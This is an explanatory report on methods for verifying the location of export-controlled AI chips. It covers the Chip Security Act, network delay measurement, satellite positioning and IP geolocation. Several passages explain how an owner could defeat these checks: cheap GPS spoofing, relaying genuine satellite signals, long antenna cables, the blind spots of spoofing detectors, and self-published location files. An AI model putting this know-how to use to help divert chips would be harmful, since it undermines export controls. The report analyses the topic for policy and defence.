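# Ways to locate AI chips without measuring network delay

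## What must a method show to establish where a chip is?

AI chips are processors built for training or running AI models, and Nvidia's data-center GPUs are the best-known kind. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China and several other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, can refuse a license or grant one for a named buyer and destination. It is much harder for BIS to find out a year later whether the chip is still there. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid, and location verification refers to the methods that might reveal it.

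### The gap after the sale

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, gives an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise wrote an October 2026 report on chip tracking with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. US indictments and press investigations have exposed just over ten schemes, which set a minimum, and the research groups Epoch AI and CNAS have built statistical models on those cases. The true total would be twice the detected total if half of all smuggling went undetected, but ten times that total if the share were nine-tenths.

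Factories outside the United States make most of the chips that US companies design, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, which makes diversion easier. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, said that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them on to China and then disappears. These shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers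 with Nvidia chips into China.

BIS works from trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and occasional checks on foreign buyers. These sources produce cases but provide little information about where any given chip is today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that license applications and export filings give BIS a running total of what companies have shipped to a customer, not an inventory of what the customer now holds. The law puts little pressure on sellers, because Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know of an intended diversion. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up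 after the first export.

Location is only part of what the controls cover. Avellar and Grunewald separate it from the questions of who uses the chip and what they do with its computing power. A chip can be in the correct rack in Malaysia while a prohibited customer rents it over the internet, and no location check can detect this.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main attempt to close the gap by law is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The original version defined this broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. A July 2025 House draft added examples, including periodic on-site audits and periodic certifications by a US-headquartered entity.

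The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, quotes that version at length in a critique, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination as one of about four acceptable mechanisms. The Commerce Department picks the mechanism and one is enough, so on-site audits alone could satisfy a bill that many people describe as a chip-tracking mandate. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the options as facility inspections, company attestations or location signals that the chip itself sends.

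Any mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has "illegally diverted" the chip "to destinations of concern". The requirement would take effect within a year of enactment, compared with 180 days in the 2025 bill. The text that Huizenga filed as an amendment in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the one-year deadline. A companion rule would require companies to report to BIS if a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden places. The committee text would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to set up a register of the location and user of each advanced chip sold abroad. Rehman objects to the register being optional, and also to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them.

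The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's technical staff had privately said the company could implement the mandates. Newsroom America notes that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

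By July 2026 supporters were trying to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, gave it on 3 December. House Republicans then published the package, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency on that text, describes a cap on chip shipments to China and a duty to refuse licenses for the most advanced chips, but does not mention the Chip Security Act. The early-December deal makes the Chip Security Act's inclusion likely, but as of 9 December 2026 this was unconfirmed,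 and the package was still a bill.

### Three claims about location

"Where is this chip?" can stand for three different claims, and a method that supports one of them may be useless for another.

The weakest claim is that the chip is not in country X. This is mostly what export controls need, and it is also what the Chip Security Act calls for. The verifier (the regulator, seller or auditor who needs to know) only has to rule out certain places, not learn where the chip is. The difficulty depends on how far the chip is from those places. A very rough location estimate is enough to show that a chip in Brazil is not in China. But Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a method with an error of several hundred kilometers cannot tell the two apart.

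A stronger claim is that the chip is at site Y. If Y is outside the forbidden countries, proving this also proves the weaker claim, but it takes more evidence. The verifier needs a location fix precise enough to single out one facility and a record of which chips belong there. An inspector who counts 4,000 chips in a hall learns little without a list of the serial numbers that should be in it, which is why proposals for location checks often include a central chip registry. A fix that is merely consistent with Y is weaker evidence than it looks, because a circle 1,000 km across that contains the declared data center also contains many others.

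The third claim concerns finding a chip whose location is unknown. The chip may have gone missing from an inventory, or a regulator may be looking for large undeclared clusters. The verifier has no candidate site to test and usually no cooperative owner. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, IAPS, 2024), the first report to compare the main methods for verifying chip location, treats finding a chip from scratch as the general problem and ruling out restricted countries as a narrower, much easier one. For detecting clusters, Brass and Aarne judge a location estimate impractical if its error exceeds several kilometers.

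If a chip fails to prove that it is at a claimed site, that does not prove it is somewhere else. A chip that never responds may be in a forbidden country, but it may also be in a crate or broken. Investigators can still use the lack of a response to decide where to look first, and the reporting rule in the Chip Security Act would turn it into that kind of lead. Every location claim also goes out of date, because a chip that was at site Y on Monday can be on an aircraft by Wednesday.

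### Binding: which chip did the method locate?

Location methods often locate something other than the chip, so a method must also link the position it finds to the chip. For example, satellite signals are too weak to get through the walls of a typical data center, so a facility that wanted a satellite fix for its chips would put an antenna on the roof. Even if the receiver is accurate to three meters and nobody has tampered with it, the verifier learns only where the antenna is. The chips may be two floors below it, or in another country, with the owner forwarding the antenna's position along with the chips' data.

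The link between a measured location and a chip is called the binding. It has to hold for one particular chip, because smugglers divert particular chips and keep others in place for show. The binding can be physical, such as a person who follows the cable, or cryptographic, such as a signature that only one chip can produce. It can fail even when the location measurement is correct, so a verifier has to check both. Precision figures in product literature describe only the location measurement.

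### Delay measurement as the yardstick

The best-known answer to both halves is delay measurement. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A landmark server, meaning a trusted server at a known place, notes the time and sends the chip a challenge over the network. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key built into it and returns the result. The server checks the signature, which shows that this chip and no other has answered, and notes the time again. If the round trip took a time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip is at most

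*D* = *v* × *t* / 2

away from the server. Light covers about 200,000 km per second in optical fiber, or 200 km per millisecond. A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows 5 milliseconds each way and puts the chip within 1,000 km. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, and the same reply then gives a bound of 1,500 km.

Fiber speed gives the tighter circle, but it assumes that the message went through fiber, and an evader with a radio or satellite path could in principle beat it. No one can beat the speed of light in a vacuum, but a test based on that speed more often fails chips that are where their owners say they are, because ordinary internet connections are too slow to pass. Based on a moderate amount of experimentation with real connection times, IAPS expects such failures in perhaps more than half of cases.

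Solved for time, the formula gives the time limit that a verifier should set. A chip in Kaliningrad needs at least 1 millisecond to reply through fiber to a landmark server in Gdansk, so only a faster reply rules Kaliningrad out. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao, the nearest large Chinese city in IAPS's comparison, so the limit there is 6 milliseconds, or 4 at the speed of light in a vacuum. Landmark servers can therefore be sparse in South America but must be dense in East Asia and Eastern Europe.

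Detours and congestion can make the distance bound useless, but they do not make it false. One packet from Moscow to New York went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 km, against about 7,500 km in a straight line. IAPS also gives an average round trip of 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly more than between Seoul and Bratislava, though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. At fiber speed, a signal could travel 35,600 km and back in 356 milliseconds. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow does not rule out any location.

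The same asymmetry limits what an evader gains by tampering with the timing. Delaying replies only enlarges the circle, so a verifier who treats every late reply as a failure to rule out the forbidden country learns less but is not misled. An evader can speed replies up by leasing private fiber, at an estimated $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. This can cause errors in schemes that estimate position from typical internet delays, but it does not defeat the bound, since light is no faster in private fiber than in public fiber. The more serious attacks target the method's assumptions. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, a machine close to the landmark server can answer in the chip's place, and if someone takes control of the server, its clock readings can't be trusted.

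Delay measurements from several servers give overlapping circles, and the chip must lie somewhere in the region where they overlap. With excellent coverage, the better algorithms reach a median error below 10 km, but in less favorable conditions the error rises to hundreds of kilometers. Satellite and mobile-network positioning are orders of magnitude more precise, but IAPS still prefers delay measurement for chips because the other two are much easier to spoof.

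The technique also requires the chip to have power, a network connection and working software. Avellar and Grunewald note that it therefore can't locate chips during shipping or warehousing, and much diversion happens in transit. A smuggled chip can be located only once its new owner plugs it in, and then only if it responds. For chips in use, the technique is close to deployment. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. Outside estimates put the cost of the server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

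Satellite navigation and mobile networks can also locate a device by timing signals, but they use radio signals received by an antenna. A satellite-navigation receiver works out its own position by comparing the arrival times of broadcasts from several satellites, and a mobile network can time signals between a handset and its masts. In this report, delay measurement means timing a message sent over a data network to the chip and back. The chip signs the reply, which binds the measurement to that chip without any extra hardware.

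### Who is trying to deceive the verifier?

How secure a method has to be depends on who wants to defeat it. IAPS uses three classes of adversary, with terms borrowed from Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024):

| Class | Resources | Attitude to being caught | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Low | Strongly averse | A US technology company |
| Covertly adversarial | Moderate to high | Prefers to avoid it | An international shell company |
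| Openly adversarial | High | Indifferent | A hostile state or its intelligence agency |

For the first class, accurate but insecure methods are probably enough. A large company under close supervision has little to gain from faking a position report and much to lose, so the threat of punishment is the main deterrent. Covert adversaries require strong security in software or hardware. For open adversaries, the paper calls for provable security but says that no current method of location verification provides it. It still argues for deploying delay measurement because an imperfect check is worth having, like a spam filter that misses the cleverest spam. Such a check raises the cost of running an illicit cluster and can catch evaders who make mistakes.

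The classes pair greater resources with greater boldness, but smugglers do not always fit this pattern. The shell companies in Grunewald's account plan to vanish, so they have little reason to fear a later investigation, even if their budgets are modest. The threat of later punishment is a weak deterrent against them, and a check that works quickly is more useful than one that is merely hard to fool.

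### CSET's four criteria

The 2026 CSET report sets four requirements, as Feldgoise explained to Tavenner: an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Binding fits most naturally under the first, since a verifier who cannot connect a reading to a particular chip cannot check where that chip is. The accuracy needed depends on the claim. Accuracy to within 500 km is enough to show that a chip in Brazil is not in China, but not to identify the building it is in. A secure method must withstand the adversary the verifier actually faces, and the method must be repeatable because chips move.

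CSET applied the criteria to five categories of method. Three are inspections, done in person, by video, or by mail, with the owner sending in the chip. The fourth is inventory management tools, software that tracks the equipment a data center runs. The fifth is geolocation, which CSET splits into satellite-based methods, "topology-based" methods that infer a position from the networks a chip connects to, and delay measurement, which it calls ping-based location verification.

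In CSET's assessment, only physical inspections and delay measurement meet all four criteria, and delay measurement was the more cost-effective of the two in its simulations. The other methods all fall short on security, and some also fall short on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. The Chip Security Act is more permissive, since the Commerce Department could also accept a company's own attestation.

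## Can a satellite-navigation receiver show where a chip is?

Satellite navigation works almost anywhere outdoors, is free to use and is far more precise than delay measurement. For locating chips, its two weaknesses are weak security and poor reception inside data centers. Both come from how a receiver works out its position.

### Four satellites, four unknowns

GPS, the US system, had 31 working satellites in 2024. They orbit more than 20,000 km above the ground, and each carries atomic clocks. Each satellite constantly broadcasts its own fixed pattern of pulses, called a code, and a slow stream of data called the navigation message. The message contains the time of transmission and the satellite's orbit. Galileo, the European system, works on the same principle.

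The receiver holds a copy of every code. It shifts a copy in time until it lines up with the incoming signal, which shows when the signal arrived (Ranganathan, Ólafsdóttir and Capkun, 2016, *SPREE*). The arrival time minus the transmission time is the travel time, and multiplying that by the speed of light gives the distance. A signal from 20,000 km away takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive.

If the receiver had a perfect clock, three satellites would be enough. Three distances leave two possible points, and one of them is normally far out in space. But receivers have cheap clocks, and light travels about 300 m in a microsecond. A clock that is one microsecond fast makes every satellite seem 300 m too far away, and one that is a millisecond fast makes the error 300 km.

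The receiver reads all the arrival times off the same clock, so the error is the same for every satellite. It can therefore treat the clock error as one more unknown and use a fourth satellite to solve for it:

*r*ᵢ = √((*x* − *x*ᵢ)² + (*y* − *y*ᵢ)² + (*z* − *z*ᵢ)²) + *c* × *b*, for *i* = 1, 2, 3, 4

Here *r*ᵢ is the measured range to satellite *i*, (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) is that satellite's position from the navigation message, and *c* is the speed of light. There are four equations for the four unknowns, which are the receiver's coordinates *x*, *y* and *z* and its clock error *b*.

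Subtracting the first equation from the other three removes *c* × *b* and leaves three equations for the position, so the position depends only on the differences between the measured ranges. Anything that delays all the signals equally changes *b* but not *x*, *y* or *z*. This allows a receiver with a poor clock to find its position, but it also causes most of the problems with using a receiver to locate a chip.

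GPS is accurate enough for this purpose. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks it every quarter at fixed stations, most of them in North America. For July to September 2025, the FAA's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2025) gives a horizontal error of at most 1.64 m for 95% of the time in Minneapolis, the best of the listed sites, and 7.93 m in Honolulu, the worst. The Honolulu figure rose to 14.09 m on the quarter's worst day for solar storms. The US government's published standard allows an error of 8 m as a global average and 15 m at the worst site. *An Analysis of Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance for 2024* (Stein, Finn and colleagues, 2025) found that the basic civilian signal met every standard examined for 2024.

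These figures are for good antennas with a clear view of the sky. IAPS gives errors of about 3 to 100 m for most uses. Even a location that is off by 100 m is usually enough to identify a data center campus.

### Why the signal fails indoors

A GPS signal can be as weak as 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts when it reaches the ground, which is weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise. The receiver can pick the signal out only by searching for a known code, and may lose it if walls weaken it much further.

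Engineers measure the loss of signal power through a wall in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB cuts the power to a tenth. A common planning figure for homes is a loss of 20 dB, which leaves 1% of the power. Metal-coated windows in modern buildings cause losses of 20 to 45 dB, and some measurements reach 50 dB, which leaves one part in 100,000. In one set of tests, these windows caused more loss than a concrete-block wall. The figures come from studies of mobile-phone reception, but they cover frequencies above and below the main GPS frequency of 1.575 gigahertz.

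Losses from successive barriers add up in decibels, so two layers that each block 20 dB let through one ten-thousandth of the signal's power. A phone beside a window at home may still be able to work out its position, but an AI chip sits under a heat sink in a metal case, in a steel rack, often with other floors above it. IAPS thinks chips in data centers are unlikely to receive satellite signals consistently, because of the metal around them and radio interference from other equipment.

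*GPMS*, by a group that includes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tsinghua University, proposes panels that redirect satellite signals from outdoors into a building. The system works out which panel a signal came through and uses the panels as reference points to locate the user. This suits a shopper finding their way with a phone, but in a data center the owner would install the panels and report where they are, so the verifier would be relying on the party it wants to check.

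### A roof antenna reports the roof

The usual remedy is a roof antenna cabled to the receiver. Some data centers already have one, because a receiver that solves for *b* also gives the exact time, and computers that share a database need synchronized clocks. Google has kept GPS receivers with dedicated antennas in its data centers for this purpose since at least 2012. A smaller operator can get the time over the internet instead, so a verifier cannot count on every site having an antenna.

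The cable delays every satellite's signal by the same amount. If it is 100 m long and signals pass through it at two-thirds of the speed of light, each signal arrives 500 nanoseconds late and each measured range is 150 m too long. A receiver clock that is 500 nanoseconds fast would have the same effect, so the receiver adds the 500 nanoseconds to *b* and reports the position of the antenna, correct to within a few meters. The receiver's own position is not in the equations. Technicians who install a receiver for timekeeping have to correct the time for the length of the cable, but the position needs no correction.

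The equations also hold for a cable of any length. If someone carried the signals over optical fiber to another city, a receiver there would still report the position of the original roof, but with a larger clock error.

### On the chip, on the board or in the rack

The receiver itself is cheap, and manufacturers already put satellite receivers into watches and small asset trackers. The possible places for it differ in how much space it takes up and how firmly its reading is tied to one chip.

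| Place | Cost and space | Binding to the chip |
|---|---|---|
| On the chip | A design change before fabrication; competes for scarce space on the silicon | Strongest: the chip computes and signs its own fix |
| On the server board | A small module and an antenna socket on each server | Depends on a protected link between module and chip |
| In the rack | One receiver for many chips, perhaps an existing time server | Weakest: the chips get their position over the owner's local network |

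Wherever the receiver sits, it needs an antenna outside. The GPS wavelength is about 19 cm, so a normal antenna is a few centimeters across, too large to fit on the chip. An on-chip receiver would need a connection to the roof, and a hall with thousands of chips would need cables and splitters to feed them all. IAPS considers adding the hardware feasible but expects chip makers to resist giving up space on the chip. A module on the board avoids that objection, but the maker would have to pair it with particular chips, because a technician can swap either one. Adding receivers to servers that are already installed is even harder.

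The binding matters because a position sent as ordinary data is easy to fake. An owner who controls the software between the receiver and the verifier can enter false coordinates without any radio equipment. Phones have a developer setting for this.

Plausibility checks catch only crude fakes. Ootani (2026), in *Graduated Trust Gating for IoT Location Verification*, scored reported positions on five signs: speed, suspiciously perfect accuracy, sudden jumps, the scatter of repeated fixes, and agreement with nearby mobile masts or Wi-Fi. A phone whose reported position jumped from Tokyo to Miami failed at once. A false position about 550 m from the true one passed every check at the normal threshold, and a stricter threshold only referred it for stronger verification. Such checks are even less effective for installed chips, because the chips do not move and tests of speed and jumps would not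 flag a false position that has been steady since the first day. Ootani concedes that an attacker who controls the satellite, network and sensor signals can get past all five checks, and a data center's owner controls all of those signals.

If the chip computes its own position and signs it with its built-in key, nobody can falsify the position by typing in coordinates. The signature only proves that this chip reported this position, so the signals at the antenna could still have been fake.

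### Imitating an open signal

The codes and message format of civilian GPS are public so that anyone can build a receiver, but this also lets anyone build a transmitter that imitates the satellites. The genuine signals are so weak that a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out. In this attack, called spoofing, the receiver locks on to the stronger signals and computes whatever position and time they imply.

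Fooling a receiver is cheap. IAPS cites a 2018 demonstration that cost the researchers about $200 to develop and carry out. Ranganathan and colleagues mention a signal generator that costs less than $300 to build and a drone hijacking with equipment worth less than $1,000. In 2013 a team from the University of Texas steered an $80 million yacht off course without any of its instruments detecting the attack. ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) describes an annual event at which the Norwegian authorities attack receivers so that manufacturers can test them. Simple receivers are still constantly fooled there.

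If every receiver in a data hall takes its signal from the same roof antenna, one false signal gives them all the same false position, so faking the location of many chips costs no more than faking the location of one. Even with a receiver in every chip, the verifier might have no more independent evidence than one antenna provides.

A "region-locked" chip refuses to run outside permitted places. According to IAPS, its owner could feed it a signal from a permitted place, and the regulator could not tell that the reported location was false.

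Most research on spoofing assumes an outsider who attacks someone else's receiver. A ship's captain, for example, wants to know where the ship is and would help detect an attack. With a diverted chip, the attacker owns the receiver, the antenna and the building, and can take as long as necessary. A defense that works well for ships may therefore be much less effective for chips.

### SPREE: looking for a second signal

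SPREE is a GPS receiver that Ranganathan and colleagues built to resist even the "seamless takeover" attack. In this attack, the attacker transmits signals that match the genuine ones exactly, slowly raises their power until the target receiver follows them, and only then begins to shift them. Nothing looks wrong because the receiver never loses its signal.

An ordinary receiver locks on to the strongest copy of each satellite's signal and ignores the rest as noise, but the genuine signal is still present during an attack. SPREE assigns at least two tracking channels to each satellite, one to follow the strongest copy and another to search for a weaker one. If it finds two copies that arrive at clearly different times, it raises an alarm. It also checks the navigation messages against its own clock and against each other, because an attacker can alter the data as well as the timing.

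Reflections from buildings create second copies too. Most of them arrive less than 300 to 400 nanoseconds late, so SPREE raises an alarm only when two copies are more than 500 nanoseconds apart. An attacker can therefore shift each range by up to 150 m undetected. How far this moves the computed position depends on where the satellites are in the sky. Ranganathan and colleagues calculated the worst case for 73 arrangements of four satellites recorded on the road. The largest undetected displacement averaged 455 m and was under 1 km in most cases. The exceptions involved satellites low on the horizon. SPREE detected all the attacks in a public set of recordings from the University of Texas, and it raised no false alarms in more than 200 km of test drives.

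*Spotr* (2020), a paper on a different detection method, argues that SPREE has difficulty telling a false signal from a reflection. Ranganathan and colleagues acknowledge that their receiver cannot yet identify which of two copies of a signal is genuine. It can therefore give a warning but cannot recover the true position, though a warning would be enough for a verifier.

IAPS objects that spoofing-resistant receivers typically need extra hardware, such as several antennas or gyroscopes, which would not fit on an AI chip. Many designs do need such hardware, but SPREE uses only one antenna. Its designers say that a modern receiver could adopt the method through a firmware update. Such receivers have 32 to 128 channels and seldom pick up more than 11 satellites at once, so they have enough channels to assign two to each satellite.

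A more serious problem for chips is that SPREE needs the genuine signals to reach the antenna. At sea an attacker can hardly prevent this, because canceling the genuine signals would require knowing the antenna's position to the centimeter and canceling every reflection as well. But a data center's owner decides where the antenna goes, and the building already blocks most of the satellite signal. If the antenna receives only false signals, there is no second copy for SPREE to detect, so the 1 km limit does not apply to a chip whose owner is the attacker.

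### Several antennas and secret codes

Another defense compares signals at several antennas. Genuine signals come from satellites across the sky, while a simple spoofer sends all its false signals from one transmitter. The path from that transmitter to a given antenna delays all the false signals equally, which changes the receiver's calculated clock error but not its calculated position. Receivers 20 m apart will therefore report the same position instead of positions 20 m apart. Ranganathan and colleagues discuss a 2011 proposal of this kind by Tippenhauer and others, in which synchronized receivers at known distances from each other leave the attacker few places to transmit from.

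The verifier must be sure that the antennas stand where the plan shows them, under open sky and with nothing else connected to their cables. An inspector could confirm this during a visit, but the owner can rearrange the cables afterwards, and an inspector in the building can also read the serial numbers on the chips. Several antennas also cost more to install than one, and reflections can cause errors in methods that rely on a signal's direction.

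Military GPS signals use secret codes, which an attacker without the keys cannot imitate. But every receiver has to hold secret material, and Ranganathan and colleagues consider distributing and managing it impractical for most civilian uses. It would be especially impractical for AI chips, because the US government would have to put military secrets into hundreds of thousands of commercial products and ship them abroad, some of them to buyers it suspects of diversion. Galileo has a comparable encrypted service, also reserved for government users.

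### Authenticated civilian signals

Europe's Galileo satellites now add cryptographic authentication data to their civilian navigation messages. A receiver can check this data with public keys that anyone may download, so users don't need to be given any secrets. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025 and is the first part of Europe's method for authenticating civilian signals.

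Adoption of OSNMA has been quick. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph (a device that records driving times) that uses OSNMA. The tachograph is one of the closer parallels to a tracked chip, since a haulage company may want to falsify its own records. The semiconductor company Qualinx has built OSNMA into a chip for wearables and asset trackers. Furuno, a Japanese manufacturer, has presented an OSNMA receiver for timekeeping in critical infrastructure. Data centers use their roof antennas for timekeeping too.

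OSNMA confirms only the numbers in the equations that come from the navigation message, namely the satellite positions *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ and *z*ᵢ and the time of transmission. It does not confirm the arrival times, so an attacker can still change the measured ranges *r*ᵢ by repeating a genuine message with altered timing. The European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing.

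The second part, the Signal Authentication Service, is meant to protect the ranges. Galileo encrypts the code on one of its signals. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that a server publishes stretches of this code in advance, encrypted again with keys that the satellites broadcast only later through OSNMA. The receiver downloads these stretches and records the incoming signal. When a key arrives, the receiver decrypts the matching stretch and looks for it in the recording. A forger could not have known the code at the moment of transmission, and the receiver never has to store a secret. The receiver can repeat the check every 30 seconds and gets each result after a few seconds.

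This service is newer. On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands computed their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) calls this the first real-world positioning with the new service. Validation is due in 2027, before the service officially opens. The service will be free and available worldwide.

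The United States is behind with its counterpart, Chimera. It is also designed to authenticate the orbit data and the range measurements together, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2019), and has a slow and a fast channel. *GPS Spoofing Resilience via NMA/Watermarks Authentication and IMU Prediction* studies how a moving user can rely on motion sensors between checks. A chip in a rack doesn't move, so it could wait for the next check.

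Chimera's test satellite, NTS-3, launched in August 2025 as the laboratory's first major navigation demonstration since 1977 (Albon, 2025, *Space Force launches satellite to explore new GPS technology*). The launch was more than three years late, and the program was planned to run over 100 experiments in about a year (Mesch, 2025, *NTS-3 experimental satellite finally scheduled for launch after Vulcan delays*). That year has passed, but the laboratory does not appear to have published any Chimera results by early December 2026. It is also unclear when ordinary GPS satellites might carry the technology. The Space Force was still weighing its options in March 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Launch delays hamper near-term impact of GPS experimentation program*).

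### Relayed signals and the independent clock

Authentication proves who made a signal but not where someone received it. An attacker can pick up genuine signals in one place and relay them to a receiver in another, which navigation engineers call meaconing. The relayed signals still carry valid authentication because they originally came from the satellites. Encryption does not help either, since the attacker does not need to read or change the signals. Ranganathan and colleagues make the same point about military signals.

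Relaying works for the same reason that a roof antenna does. The relay delays all the signals equally, the delay goes into *b*, and the receiver reports the position of the distant antenna. A relay is mathematically equivalent to a very long antenna cable, so a verifier who accepts roof antennas needs some way to limit how far the antenna can be from the receiver.

A trustworthy clock could limit how far the antenna can be from the receiver. If the receiver had the exact time without help from the satellites, it could calculate its own clock error, and the rest of *b* would be the delay between the antenna and the receiver. A delay of at most one microsecond would put the antenna within 300 m, while a delay of up to one millisecond would allow 300 km. The clock would also help against forgery, because anyone can produce signals that match the unlocked code once Galileo has released a key,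 and the receiver needs the correct time to reject signals that arrive too late.

The difficulty is getting that clock. Ranganathan and colleagues report that a temperature-compensated quartz oscillator costs less than $10 and has an error of 1 to 100 parts per billion. At 100 parts per billion, it can drift by 8.6 milliseconds in a day, enough to hide a signal relayed from about 2,600 km away. At one part per billion, that distance grows by only about 26 km a day, but it is close to 800 km after a month. Atomic clocks are much more accurate, and some data centers already have them, but they belong to the owner.

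The receiver could correct its clock over the internet by exchanging messages with a trusted server. But it cannot measure how long the messages took in each direction, so after a round trip of 10 milliseconds its clock could be up to 5 milliseconds fast or slow. That is enough to hide a relay of satellite signals from 1,500 km away. The delay in the same exchange would already show that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, without an antenna or a satellite receiver. The satellite fix therefore adds very little security against a dishonest owner, though it gives a more precise location if the owner is honest.

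That may be enough for owners that IAPS classes as minimally adversarial. Such an owner could connect an authenticated receiver to an antenna it already has and have the chips sign the result, which would give the verifier a position accurate to a few meters.

Satellites could give a secure bound on a chip's distance if signals went both ways. IAPS briefly mentions the idea of a dedicated system that would measure round-trip times to satellite dishes at data centers, but it knows of none in operation. The satellite would act as a landmark server in orbit, sending a fresh challenge and timing the reply, which a relay could only delay. The chip itself would have to sign the reply, because otherwise the satellite would locate only the dish.

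## What does an IP address reveal about a chip's location?

Every message that a server sends over the internet includes an IP address, whereas a satellite fix requires an antenna with a view of the sky. IP geolocation looks up that address in a database that matches addresses to places. Advertisers, banks and streaming services already do this on a huge scale. The lookup takes a fraction of a second and usually returns the right country. But an IP address is only a label that the network uses to deliver replies, and its holder has a good deal of influence over where a database places it.

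### How a database assigns a place to an address

A central body allocates large blocks of IP addresses to five regional registries, which pass smaller blocks on to internet providers and other organizations. A geolocation database divides the addresses into ranges and gives each range a single location. The companies that compile these databases, such as MaxMind, IPinfo, IP2Location and DB-IP, keep their exact methods secret, but they draw on five main kinds of evidence.

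| Evidence | What it contains | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Address registry | Name and postal address of the block's holder | The holder supplies it |
| Host names | City or airport codes in the names of routers and servers | The holder |
| Location files | A country, region and city for each block | The holder |
| User data | Customers' corrections; links between two addresses of one user | Users, possibly including the holder |
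| Network measurements | Reply times from machines at known places | The database company, but the holder decides which machine replies |

A registry entry shows where the holder receives mail, which may be far from its equipment. *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) describes a hosting company that uses North American IP addresses for a data center in Tokyo, on behalf of a customer in Estonia. The North American registry does not consider such a mismatch a violation of its policy. An employee of one registry said the registry checks applicants before it hands out a block of addresses, but investigates afterwards only if someone complains.

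Registry entries are still right most of the time. Beverly and colleagues used reply times to locate 62,084 blocks of IPv4 addresses, the older and scarcer type, and found 98.2% of them fully consistent with the registry. The share was 92.2% for the African registry. The test could only distinguish between the registries' regions, which are roughly the size of continents. Malaysia and China are in the same region, so a block moved from one to the other would probably have passed.

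Some databases repeat the registry's errors. For the blocks found to be in the wrong region, IPinfo listed the correct region for 65 to 92%, depending on the registry, compared with 19 to 47% for MaxMind and 7 to 38% for DB-IP. One of the three researchers works for IPinfo.

Host names are a less formal source of location information. Network engineers often put a city or airport code in a router's name, and *Overconfident Coordinates* (2026) describes software that decodes these names. The names are useful because engineers write them for their own convenience, but engineers can also write misleading ones.

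A holder can influence the databases most directly by publishing a location file, or geofeed. The RFC Editor published the format in 2020 as RFC 8805. Each line of the file gives a block of addresses and its country, region and city. The holder puts a link in its registry entry, and database companies download the file. *Geoflaw* (Gasser and Beverly, 2026) found more than 5,000 such files in November 2026, covering nearly 335 million IPv4 addresses.

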